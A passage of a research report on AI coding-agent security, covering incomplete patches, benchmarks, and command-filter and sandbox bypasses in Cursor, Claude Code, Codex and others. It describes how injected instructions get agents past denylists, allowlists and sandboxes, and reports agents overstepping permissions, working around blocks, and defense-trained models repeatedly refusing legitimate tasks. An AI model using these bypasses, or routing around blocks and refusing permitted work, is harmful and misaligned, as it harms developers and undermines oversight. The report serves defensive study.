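Both studies help explain why developers miss paths. Qi and colleagues note that a vulnerability report often identifies only one attack path, so developers patch that one first and find the others later. Liu and colleagues studied 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel, though Garware cites the study as listing thousands. They found three common causes. Some developers fixed the symptom of a crash instead of its origin, some understood the flaw but overlooked similar code elsewhere, and some made a new mistake in the fix. In one case, developers corrected several Linux file systems but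 overlooked tmpfs, which keeps files in memory.

Overlooked code of this kind is fairly easy to search for. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used software to look for code resembling what earlier patches had changed. Across 1,615 kernel CVEs, they found two incomplete fixes that nobody had reported. AI tools can probably search more thoroughly now.

Incomplete patches are hard to recognize from the patched code alone. Qi and colleagues tested seven specialized detection models on 1,294 samples of code from before and after the final fix, and every model classified fewer than half of them correctly. Labeling every sample "vulnerable" would have been right 57% of the time. The researchers left out general-purpose language models, which might have seen the published fixes in training, so the result does not show how well current AI systems would do.

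Google's reviews of exploited flaws answer a different question. They start from zero-days, which are flaws that attackers used before the vendor had a patch, and ask how many resembled flaws that were already public. The figures are now history:

- In 2020, 25% of the zero-days that researchers detected were closely related to earlier public flaws, according to Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021).
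- In the first half of 2022, at least 9 of 18 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, as Stone (2022) of Project Zero reported. Four of them were variants of zero-days from 2021.
- In the whole of 2022, the count was 17 of 41, or 41%, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*.

The Google percentages describe the flaws that attackers chose, while the 2.6% describes all patches on record, so the 41% is not a patch failure rate. Both sets of figures can be true if attackers pay particular attention to recently patched code. The Google figures show that real attackers exploit close relatives of patched flaws, but not that the same attackers had used the earlier flaws.

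A variant can also appear after a complete fix. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traces one zero-day to a flaw that developers had fully repaired in 2013. Three years later, other developers reintroduced it while reorganizing the code, and it remained until attackers were found using it in January 2022. Developers therefore have to keep testing the invariant whenever the code changes, even after the patch.

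### When AI writes the patch

Project Zero also complained that many fixes block only the demonstration attack without addressing the root cause, according to iTnews' *Poor patching creates easy zero-day vulnerability reuse* (2022). AI coding agents often write fixes with the same flaw.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, which compiles and runs Ruby programs. A mistake in the compiler could leave a function's arguments in the wrong form, and mruby would crash later when another part of it tried to read them. The human developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the reported attack. Other routines that read arguments had no such check, so a similar operation could still cause a crash. Some inputs also passed the check and made mruby continue with the wrong arguments, without any error.

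PatchBench, a benchmark by Shen and colleagues, has 213 tasks based on real flaws in C and C++ programs. Each task gives an agent the code, an input that crashes the program and a crash report. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions named in that report, so an agent has to trace the problem back to its source. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and altered the surrounding code. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the published human ones, which suggests the models remembered them.

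A patch had to prevent the original crash and crashes from other inputs that triggered the same flaw. The researchers found these inputs by fuzzing, which generates large numbers of altered inputs. The patched program also had to give the right output on ordinary inputs and pass the project's own tests.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped the related crashes too | Passed every check | Failed patches that guarded only the symptom |
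|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 41 of 81 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 47 of 87 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 39 of 72 |

The last column covers patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. About half of them addressed only the symptom, typically by checking a size or testing for a missing value near the crash. Malformed data could still reach the same flaw by another path.

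Testing with more crashing inputs would not have caught all of these patches. The percentages for Codex imply that only 33 of its 81 failed patches let a related input crash the program. At least 8 of the 41 symptom-only patches must therefore have stopped every crash in the test but failed because the program no longer behaved correctly.

Replaying the original attack also gave a misleading ranking of the agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped the original crash in 96.2% of tasks but passed every check in only 42.3%, slightly fewer than the Gemini agent in the table. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex improved only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

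The benchmark is designed to be hard for agents that patch near the crash, so its failure rates can't be assumed to apply to ordinary flaws. It also doesn't compare agents with human developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Success rates were even lower in other tests, though those tests used different flaws and standards. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) found that 24.8% of 319 AI-written patches for Java flaws were fully correct. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, 26% of more than 6,000 patches for six recent flaws fixed the flaw completely without side effects.

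PatchBench's checks can also miss incomplete fixes. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches by hand and found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed every check still left part of the root cause in place, because none of the generated inputs had reached it.

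## What happened as coding agents moved from command lists to sandboxes?

PraisonAI's developers added the same gate to more code paths, while the company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, changed its gate. In 2025 the company switched from a list of forbidden commands to a list of permitted ones, and later that year it added a sandbox, but researchers found ways past all three.

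Coding agents such as Cursor's install packages and run tests through a shell, the program that carries out typed commands on a computer. Whatever they run has the developer's rights, including access to passwords and keys on the machine. Asking the developer before every command is safest but slow, so most coding agents offer an automatic mode that runs some commands without asking. Command lists determine which commands can run this way, and a sandbox limits the damage they can do. Both matter only after an injection has worked and the model attempts to run something for the attacker.

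### Forbidden commands

In mid-2025, users of Cursor's automatic mode could write a denylist of commands that needed their approval. The agent ran everything else by itself. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) described four ways for a compromised agent to run a listed command without approval. In one of them, the agent saved the command in a script and ran the script, which the denylist did not cover.

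The other three relied on the shell to turn harmless-looking text into the forbidden command. Before running a command, a shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any nested command to insert its output. A denylist filter checks the text before any of this happens. To determine for certain what a command will do, the filter would have to repeat all of the shell's steps with the same settings and files.

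Cursor first replied that users should have written better lists, for instance by forbidding the shells themselves, which would have stopped some of the methods. But Backslash Security showed that every command on a list has infinitely many other spellings that the shell treats as identical, so no finite list can include them all. Respelled commands are a worse problem for the defender than reworded injections, because a respelled command works every time and a reworded injection may not.

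The denylist could therefore stop an agent from running a listed command by mistake, but it barely limited an attacker who knew the list existed. Cursor deprecated it in version 1.3, and Backslash Security later reported that it had been removed.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also lets users forbid commands with deny rules. These failed for a different reason, according to Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026). Claude Code split a compound command into its parts and checked each part against the rules. Long commands made the program freeze, so Anthropic capped the check at 50 parts. For longer commands, Claude Code skipped the deny rules and asked the user whether to proceed. According to a comment in the code, legitimate commands are never that long. That assumption was reasonable for commands that people type, but an attacker can hide instructions in a project's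 files that lead the agent to write a much longer one.

In Adversa AI's test, Claude Code refused a forbidden command when it was submitted alone. When the same command came at the end of a long series of harmless ones, Claude Code displayed a message that there were too many parts to check and offered to run them all. Adversa AI's post says the rules were "silently bypassed". That is too strong for a developer at the screen, because the prompt shows that the check did not happen. It is more accurate for automated pipelines, where nobody is there to answer the prompt and the software may approve by default.

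Anthropic had written a second parser that applied the deny rules before it stopped analyzing a long command, but the public version of Claude Code did not use it. As with PraisonAI, a correct check existed but was missing from one path. Adversa AI attributes the flaw to the compute a language model needs to run security checks. However, in proposing a fix, it says that matching the deny rules takes little compute, and the internal ticket it cites was about a frozen screen. Two days after publishing, Adversa AI added that version 2.1.90 seemed to have fixed the flaw.

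### Permitted commands

Backslash Security advised Cursor's users to switch to the allowlist, under which the agent may run listed commands but must ask for approval before running any others. A dangerous command that nobody thought of then needs approval, whereas under a denylist it would run. This works only if Cursor correctly identifies every program that a command will start and the listed programs are harmless however the agent uses them.

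Eight days after that advice appeared, the security firm HiddenLayer told Cursor about a flaw in the allowlist. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes how a mistake in Cursor's command parsing let an attacker run an unlisted command inside a permitted one without the user's approval. The flaw, CVE-2025-62354, affected versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0, so people who took the advice that summer were probably exposed to it. Cursor took 99 days to confirm a fix. It told HiddenLayer that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its new sandbox.

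In August 2025 Cursor received another report, from the security firm Pillar Security, about a flaw that attackers could exploit even when the allowlist was empty. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that Cursor's check looked for programs, but a shell also runs some commands itself, without starting a program. Cursor treated these built-in commands as safe and ran them without asking. Some of them change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. An attacker could use these commands to change what a permitted program would do, so that a developer who approved a familiar command was unknowingly approving the attacker's code. Other versions of the attack needed no approval.

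Researchers described the underlying trick in 2020, but at the time an attacker needed access to the victim's machine and had to carry out each step by hand. An agent that follows injected instructions will carry out every step for the attacker.

Cursor's first mitigation "appears incomplete", in Lisichkin's words, because it addressed particular ways of triggering the flaw and left the general weakness open. Cursor had called the problem systemic in September. Its final fix required the user's approval for any command that the parser could not classify. Asking before running these commands, instead of running them automatically, also stops variants that nobody has found yet, which the first mitigation could not do. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* lists version 2.3 as the first with the fix.

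Recognizing a command does not help when the permitted program is itself dangerous. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a list of safe commands that included one for viewing a project's history. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that this command could do far more than display text when run with certain options. OpenAI patched the high-severity flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for it.

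The environment-variable gap also appeared in another company's product. In September 2026, eight months after Cursor's fix, HiddenLayer published an advisory on Mistral Vibe, a coding agent that ignored environment variables when deciding whether a command could run without approval. A second advisory from the same day describes a list of commands that Mistral Vibe approved automatically without checking which files they opened.

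### Eleven agents compared

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey, gives some idea of how much filter design matters. The researchers tried five kinds of tricks for disguising or replacing a destructive command on eleven popular open-source agents. They ran the cases directly against each agent's filter, if it had one, and then tested the weak agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model.

| Defense | Agents | Result |
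|---|---|---|
| Filter on the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | opencode missed 16 of 16 cases and Goose 22 of 23; Hermes failed on all five kinds |
| Filter that first splits the command as a shell would | Cline (optional feature), Roo-Code | Missed 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 |
| No filter; the user approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Nothing left once the user turns approval off |
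| Disposable sandbox | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Held by default; nothing left when the user runs the agent outside it |
| Evaluator that asks when unsure | Continue | None of 21 cases ran without asking |

The survey reports that ten of the eleven agents were exploitable. Five of them had a filter that failed, and the other five were exploitable after someone had turned off the approval prompts or the sandbox. Adversa AI argues that people commonly turn these protections off, especially in automated pipelines, and that a malicious project can sometimes turn on automatic running through its own settings file. The attack also required the model to comply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a direct request to run a destructive command but complied when the same command appeared among ordinary build instructions.

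The most useful comparison is Cline, whose filter Adversa AI tested in two configurations on the same 13 hand-picked cases. The filter missed 8 cases with only a denylist and 2 with both a denylist and an allowlist. The allowlist therefore removed some of the attacker's options, at least in this agent and on these cases. In the live test, Adversa AI still got through by using a file-search program that the user had permitted and that can also delete files.

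Continue's evaluator handles a command in five steps. It splits the command into words the way the shell would. If the command contains a variable, whose value can't be determined in advance, it asks the user. It checks any nested command separately and rates the whole as at least as risky as its riskiest part. It also asks the user when one command's output feeds into a program that would run it as code. Finally, it checks the result against a list of destructive commands that it blocks even if the user has permitted them. The main difference from the other filters is that Continue asks the user about ambiguous commands instead of trying to work out everything they might do.

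That makes Continue dependent on someone answering its questions. In the editor, it blocked or asked about all 24 commands in the live test. In the automatic mode of its command-line version, which discards the questions, it stopped only the 6 commands on its blocked list, and the other 18 ran or would have run. Adversa AI calls the design "sound" but lists two remaining gaps: certain nested commands, and the many ordinary programs that become destructive with the right options. The evaluator also asks about many harmless commands, and people who tire of the questions turn on the automatic mode.

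Adversa AI and Pillar Security draw opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. Pillar's Lisichkin would abandon allowlists and let the agent run any command in an isolated environment. Adversa AI objects that isolation protects little when the agent works on a developer's real project with access to real passwords, because these are already inside the sandbox. Both are partly right, since a filter can't reliably predict what a command will do and a sandbox can't protect what the agent needs for its work.

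### Sandboxes and the programs outside them

Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that users had been allowing commands that gave the agent more power than they intended, including a file-search tool that looked harmless. Cursor built a sandbox instead of writing ever more detailed command lists, and released it on macOS in version 2.0. Sandboxed commands could read most of the computer's files but could write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they had no network access.

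The operating system enforces these limits while the command runs, so it makes no difference how the command is written. This removes a class of attacks that no command list could. Sandboxing still relies on the assumption that a file in the project folder is harmless as long as the agent can't run it outside the sandbox.

On July 20, 2026, Pillar Security published seven findings that mostly contradict this assumption. Cohen and colleagues explain that the agent usually didn't need to break the sandbox, because a trusted program outside it would later run a file the agent was allowed to write, or follow the settings in that file. Code editors include many such programs, which routinely load a project's settings, look for version-control data and start helpers in the background.

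| Product | What the defense blocked | What stayed open | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity (Google) | Listed operating-system features | Features missing from the list | Valid, but downgraded as hard to exploit |
| Antigravity | Writing to listed settings files | A settings file missing from the list | Valid, but downgraded as hard to exploit |
| Cursor | Writing outside the project | A project file that the editor's Python extension ran | Fixed |
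| Cursor | Changing version-control settings in their usual place | The same settings stored elsewhere | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Running commands outside the sandbox without approval | Commands in another product's settings format, which Cursor also obeyed | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Commands not on the safe list | Options of a command on the list | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
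| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI (Google) | Writing outside the project | Requests to Docker Desktop, a privileged program outside the sandbox | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and Google did not treat it as a vulnerability |

Several of these sandboxes had denylists. Cursor's sandbox had a rule against changing the file where Git, the standard version-control program, normally keeps a project's settings, because those settings can make Git start other programs. But the rule covered only that location, and Git can keep its settings elsewhere. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, describes the mistake as "protecting a filename instead of the thing the filename represented". Cursor's old denylist had a similar weakness, because a command can be written in many ways, just as Git settings can be stored in many places.

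Antigravity, Google's code editor, had a list of protected settings files that omitted one whose contents the editor could run when a project opened. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) expects more omissions even if that file is added, because the list contains only the names someone remembered. A list of permitted files would be stricter, but Lisichkin considers even that insufficient while the editor automatically runs settings that the agent wrote. In this view, the fix belongs in the editor, outside the sandbox.

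The flaw in how Cursor handled another product's settings is closer to a missed code path. Cursor accepted settings in Claude Code's format, which can name a command to run whenever the agent finishes a turn. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Cursor ran such commands without the approval it would have required if the agent had issued them directly. The flaw had a severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

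The Docker finding comes closest to rerouting. Lisichkin had first escaped Antigravity's sandbox, which allowed everything that Google had not forbidden. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI forbade everything they did not need, which blocked that escape. Lisichkin then looked for another and found one through Docker Desktop, which many developers have installed to run software in containers (*One Docker socket to rule them all*, 2026). Docker Desktop runs outside the sandbox, has wide access to the computer and takes requests from other programs, so an agent that could not write outside the project could have Docker Desktop do it.

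The two defenses were in different companies' products, so Lisichkin was not responding to a patch. The second route also worked in fewer setups, because it needed Docker Desktop on the machine and an agent with network access, which Cursor's users had to turn on.

Under the denylist, an attacker could run almost any command by respelling it. With a sandbox, the attacker has to find a program outside it that will act on the agent's files or requests, and sometimes has to wait for the user to act. For example, the escape from Antigravity through its settings file worked only after the user reopened the project. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, says Cursor's sandbox does a decent job of keeping the agent's own writes inside the project.

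Sandboxes therefore reduced the attacker's options, though nobody in these reports measured by how much. Cline's comparison did not include a sandbox, and Pillar Security described successful escapes but not how many attempts failed. A developer's computer also has a large and growing number of helper programs, and Cohen and colleagues expect many more findings of this kind.

### What vendors count as a boundary

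Whether a vendor closes one of these routes depends partly on whether it considers the route a flaw. Lisichkin sent the Docker finding to three companies, which responded differently. Cursor rated it high severity and shipped a fix. OpenAI agreed that the behavior was unintended and paid for the report, but classed the finding as informational and declined to issue a CVE, arguing that its current permissions block such connections unless the user allows them. The Gemini CLI team said the finding was not a bug, because the documentation already describes the risk.

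OpenAI's argument is reasonable as a judgment of how many users are at risk. Its *Agent approvals & security* lists the setting that allows all local connections of this type under "Dangerous settings". But documenting the risk does not close the route for anyone who has the setting on, and companies that learn about flaws from CVE records will not hear of this one.

Google also based its two downgrades of the Antigravity findings on how hard the attacks are to carry out. For the first, it reasoned that the attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious project. Developers often download unfamiliar projects, so getting them to trust a malicious one is easier than it sounds.

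In October 2025, Cursor wrote in *Agent Security* that it did not consider the allowlist "to be a security control". By September 2026 it had extended this to all its automatic modes, which it called "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Cursor still fixed both allowlist flaws, and both have CVE numbers, but its disclaimers mean users should expect more bypasses.

Anthropic says it contains Claude with sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on outgoing traffic, which are meant "to set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A password that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, however the attacker gets control of the agent. Pillar Security's findings are consistent with this, but they show that the boundary has to include every outside program that acts on what the agent writes.

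After the GuardFall survey, a user asked on Cursor's forum whether its agent had the same weakness. The reply, in rsb's thread *Bash expansion attacks by agents*, pointed to the sandbox and a mode called Auto-review, which Cursor had made its recommended default on May 29, 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, commands on the allowlist run immediately in this mode, and other commands run in the sandbox if they can. Anything that needs more access goes to a classifier, a small language model that allows or blocks it.

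If a sandbox restriction makes a command fail, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox if the classifier approves. This spares developers many interruptions, and the classifier can read the scripts a command would run, which the old denylist never did. But a model now decides which commands can run outside the sandbox. An attacker who needs more access than the sandbox permits therefore has a reason to write commands that look harmless to the classifier, and Cursor warns that the classifier can allow calls the user would have blocked.

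## When does a defense create a new weakness?

Some defenses open a route that did not exist before. For example, an attacker who fools the classifier in Cursor's Auto-review mode gets a way out of the sandbox that would not exist without the classifier. By contrast, the code path that PraisonAI's developers missed was open before their fix and stayed open after it.

A defense like this adds a step to the attack graph or makes an existing step easier. To detect this, a developer can run the same attack on the same agent with the defense on and off. If the attack succeeds equally often in both cases, it relies on a weakness that was already there. If it succeeds more often with the defense on, or does harm that was impossible without it, the defense has created a new weakness.

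### Warnings that made an agent easier to hijack

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. It paired 16 user tasks with 9 attacker goals and tested each pair with four ways of delivering the attacker's request, for 576 scenarios. The request appeared openly in a tool's output, came with an order to disregard earlier instructions, was placed inside retrieved content such as a transaction note, or was disguised to get past filters.

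Without a defense, these attacks hijacked nine fairly small open models in 82% to 100% of scenarios. The most resistant was Qwen-3-14B, and all six defenses that the researchers tried made it worse:

| Defense on Qwen-3-14B | Scenarios hijacked | Extra hijacks out of 576 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 83.0% | 6 |
| Second model as judge | 83.9% | 11 |
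| Warning about injections | 86.3% | 25 |
| Keyword filter | 86.5% | 26 |
| Paraphrasing | 86.8% | 28 |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 88.7% | 39 |

Six extra hijacks could easily be due to chance, but 39 are harder to explain that way. Spotlighting raised the success rate of all four attacks, with the largest increase for requests inside retrieved content, from 68.1% to 81.3%. Sandwiching reduced the success rate of disguised requests from 93.1% to 88.2% but raised that of requests in retrieved content from 68.1% to 73.6%. A developer who tested sandwiching only on disguised requests would have seen the improvement and missed the increase.

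Zhu and colleagues also report results for each defense on two other models, but attacks on both succeeded so often without a defense that the success rate could barely rise. It rose from 97.4% of scenarios to between 98.4% and 100% for Qwen-2.5-14B and stayed above 99% throughout for Mistral-7B.

The paper's explanation, "adversarial distraction," is offered without a test. It is plausible for a warning, which adds text for the model to process, but less so for a keyword filter, which normally removes text.

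The increase doesn't seem to be general. *AgentShield* (2026) reports tests of spotlighting on four other models, with 512 runs per model with the defense and 512 without it. The attack success rate per run rose from 10.0% to 13.3% on GPT-4o-mini, fell from 1.8% to 0.2% on Llama 3.3 70B, and did not change on DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5-mini. The rise on GPT-4o-mini is about 17 more successful attacks and may be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues' static attacks against spotlighting and sandwiching also rarely worked.

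For Qwen-3-14B, the weakness the defense added outweighed any protection it gave. The changes on the other models were small and went in both directions, so developers have to test their own agent with and without the defense to find out whether it helps or hurts.

### The cost of training a model to resist

Defense training can also make an agent worse at its job. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave 97 AgentDojo tasks to small models with and without such training. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only in a marked part of its input. SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected text, and Meta SecAlign is a later version. Each agent had ten steps to finish a task:

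| Model | Defense training | Valid first action | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |

The agent takes its first action before it has read any outside content, so injected text cannot explain the failures at that step. StruQ models mostly wrote commands that the software could not parse. SecAlign models refused, and in one example the agent said it had no access to files although it had been given tools to access them.

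When a chatbot refuses a request by mistake, the user can rephrase it, but an agent's software usually treats the refusal as an error and asks the model to try again. The model still has the same task and the same learned caution, and the refusal is now in its context, so it often refuses again until it runs out of steps. This can also happen partway through a task. One agent checked a bank balance as asked, then declined to make the requested transfer at each of the nine remaining steps.

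If each attempt were independent, retries would nearly always rescue the task. SecAlign made Llama-3-8B refuse 47.4% of first steps, and the chance of ten such refusals in a row would be

$$0.474^{10} \approx 0.0006,$$

or less than 0.1%. In fact 36.1% of tasks ran out of steps, compared with 13.4% without the training, which suggests that a model that refuses a task once tends to keep refusing it. Malformed commands were sometimes easier to recover from. Llama-3-8B with StruQ failed 77% of its first steps but still finished 80% of its tasks.

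The paper's abstract contrasts 99% of tasks timing out with 13%, but these figures come from different models. The matching figure for undefended Mistral is 49.5%. The shares of finished and timed-out tasks always add up to 100%, so "finished" probably includes tasks that the agent got wrong. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports that an undefended Llama-3.1-8B correctly completed only 2 of 40 harmless AgentDojo tasks.

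Li and Zhao also report that defense training made models accept more attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the share of malicious prompts that the model refused fell from 82.7% to 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. But they chose 160 of the 289 malicious prompts because an undefended model refused them and a defended one did not, so the test was bound to show a drop. The test still shows the kind of mistake the training can cause. For example, StruQ made the model refuse 43 of 61 harmless technical texts, many of which contained words such as "ignore" or "override". If an agent reacts this way to its email, a stranger could stop it from working without getting it to follow any instructions.

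Defenders' best reply is that newer training avoids most of this problem. In Li and Zhao's own test, Meta SecAlign lowered task completion by only one percentage point. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that after the training, a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, up from 59.8%, while attack success fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Adaptive attacks still beat this defense, but they would have worked on an undefended model too. SecAlign did more harm than good on Mistral, where it left an agent that finished almost nothing, but defense training does not inevitably have this result.

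### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that checks what an agent reads or does. Attackers can also target the guard model, because it processes text they may have influenced. They can try to mislead it into approving something harmful or overload it so that it doesn't give a verdict in time.

Misleading a guard opens a new attack route only if the guard can grant access. When a detector that can only block misses an attack, the agent is no more exposed than it would be without the detector. But if a classifier can let commands out of a sandbox, its mistakes give the attacker access they would not otherwise have.

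Adding a guard to an agent creates a new weakness if an attacker can overload the guard. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that content an agent reads could slow its guard enough to stall the agent and others sharing the same guard. Developers can set a time limit, but they must then decide whether to allow or block the action when time runs out. Allowing it lets an attacker get past the guard by delaying it, while blocking it lets the attacker stop legitimate work. Blocking is safer for an email assistant, because a late summary does less harm than a stolen inbox, but it may be wrong for a system that people need to keep running.

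Guards can also stop legitimate work when nobody is attacking. In *AgentShield*'s tests, a detector from Protect AI flagged 2.1% of harmless texts in English, 75.0% in Arabic and 97.5% in Kurdish. It caught nearly all the Kurdish attacks only because it flagged nearly everything in Kurdish.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several ways to limit these problems. Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests with a guard model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. Injected text therefore can't reach the guard directly, and a hijacked agent can't use explanations to persuade it. But this also means the guard may be unable to determine where a detail in a command came from.

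The guard missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded what the user allowed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A quick first check alone missed 6.6% but flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

When the guard blocks something, Claude gets the reason and can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. This avoids the dead ends that Li and Zhao found, but the agent may instead look for a way around the block. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that agents are built to look for alternatives when they are denied permission. Anthropic gives an example in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish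 the same report on a public website. The guard stopped that attempt too. Anthropic's instructions tell Claude not to work around a block, and three blocks in a row or twenty in a session bring in the user.

A guard that can only block, and that stops the agent if the guard itself fails, is very likely worth having against data theft. The evidence is weaker for guards that can also grant access, because none of these studies measured how often attackers trick them into granting it.

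### Clarifying questions

An agent that asks for clarification when a request is unclear should make fewer mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start. But after each question, the agent expects new instructions.

Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, measured this with 728 scenarios built from AgentDojo. They removed one necessary detail from each request, such as a recipient or a date, so that the agent had to ask for it. The attacker's instruction then arrived together with the missing detail. The table compares this with the same instruction in ordinary tool output during a fully specified task:

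| Model | Attack success in tool output | Attack success in the reply to a question |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Near zero | Near zero |

The agent often completed the user's task as well as the attacker's, so the user might notice nothing wrong.

Most of the increase in attack success came from the channel that delivered the instruction. When Sehwag and colleagues put it in ordinary tool output after the agent had asked a question, attack success rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points on the Gemini models, barely changed on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and fell on the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Agents seem to trust answers to their own questions more than ordinary tool output.

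That trust is usually reasonable, because the answer normally comes from the user. To exploit it, an attacker has to get text into the reply. At the office, this could happen if the user pasted part of a stranger's email into the answer, or if the assistant collected answers from a document that outsiders can edit. The benchmark assumes the attacker has already done this, so its rates do not measure how often such an attack would work in practice. But each scenario had only one question and an attacker who did not adapt, and Sehwag and colleagues expect longer exchanges to be more vulnerable.

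Scanning messages for injections reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 35.7% to 27.0%, and limiting the tools available for the next action reduced it to 23.9%. Scanning is difficult because the reply the agent receives mixes the attacker's instruction with information the agent needs. Limiting tools still leaves the agent with the ones its task requires. A stricter option is to accept only the kind of answer the question calls for. If the agent has asked for a date, the software can pass on a date and discard everything else.

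*ASPI* does not measure how many errors the questions prevent, so no one can yet compare that benefit with the added risk. Asking still looks worthwhile when the user types the answer. When outsiders can write to the place the answer comes from, asking gives them a chance to attack that a complete request would not have given them.

### Approval requests that people stop reading

A person who has to approve every action may eventually approve without looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the organizers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

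Even 5% is better than the 0% an agent would get if it never asked, so unread permission requests are mostly a weak defense, not a new weakness. The ways people avoid these requests may matter more. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them.

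Giving people more control over an agent's permissions can weaken their review of its actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Another group first wrote rules that set spending, sending, deleting and reading private data each to "allow", "ask" or "never", and blocked only about 40%.

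The rules themselves caused few of the failures. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions the assistant asked them about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the group with rules saw fewer requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already made the risky decisions, but Yan did not test this. The study had a single author, some later participants were not randomly assigned, and the unwanted actions came from the assistant's own initiative instead of an attacker. For these users, the added control reduced protection by about 20 percentage points, too large a loss to justify seven fewer requests.

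Anthropic's auto mode addresses approval fatigue by letting a guard model decide instead of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers, far more than the testers did. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and people may care less about a stranger's project than their own, but that would not easily explain so large a gap. An outside test of injections is weaker evidence of the guard's effect, because only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models without a guard. With auto mode on, none did.

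Another option is to ask people for approval less often. In a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. In Anthropic's usage data, people rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay attention to larger decisions. Some of the rejected plans were probably bad rather than dangerous, so the 39% figure does not show that people would catch a dangerous one.

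## Do rules enforced outside the model leave fewer routes?

Warnings, guard models and approval requests all depend on a model or a person recognizing an attack, while a fixed rule in ordinary software applies whether or not anyone recognizes it. If a rule lets the office's assistant email only colleagues, the software blocks any message to a stranger, however the stranger got the model to write it. The attacker then has to find a harmful action that the rules allow or don't cover.

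### Three old ideas

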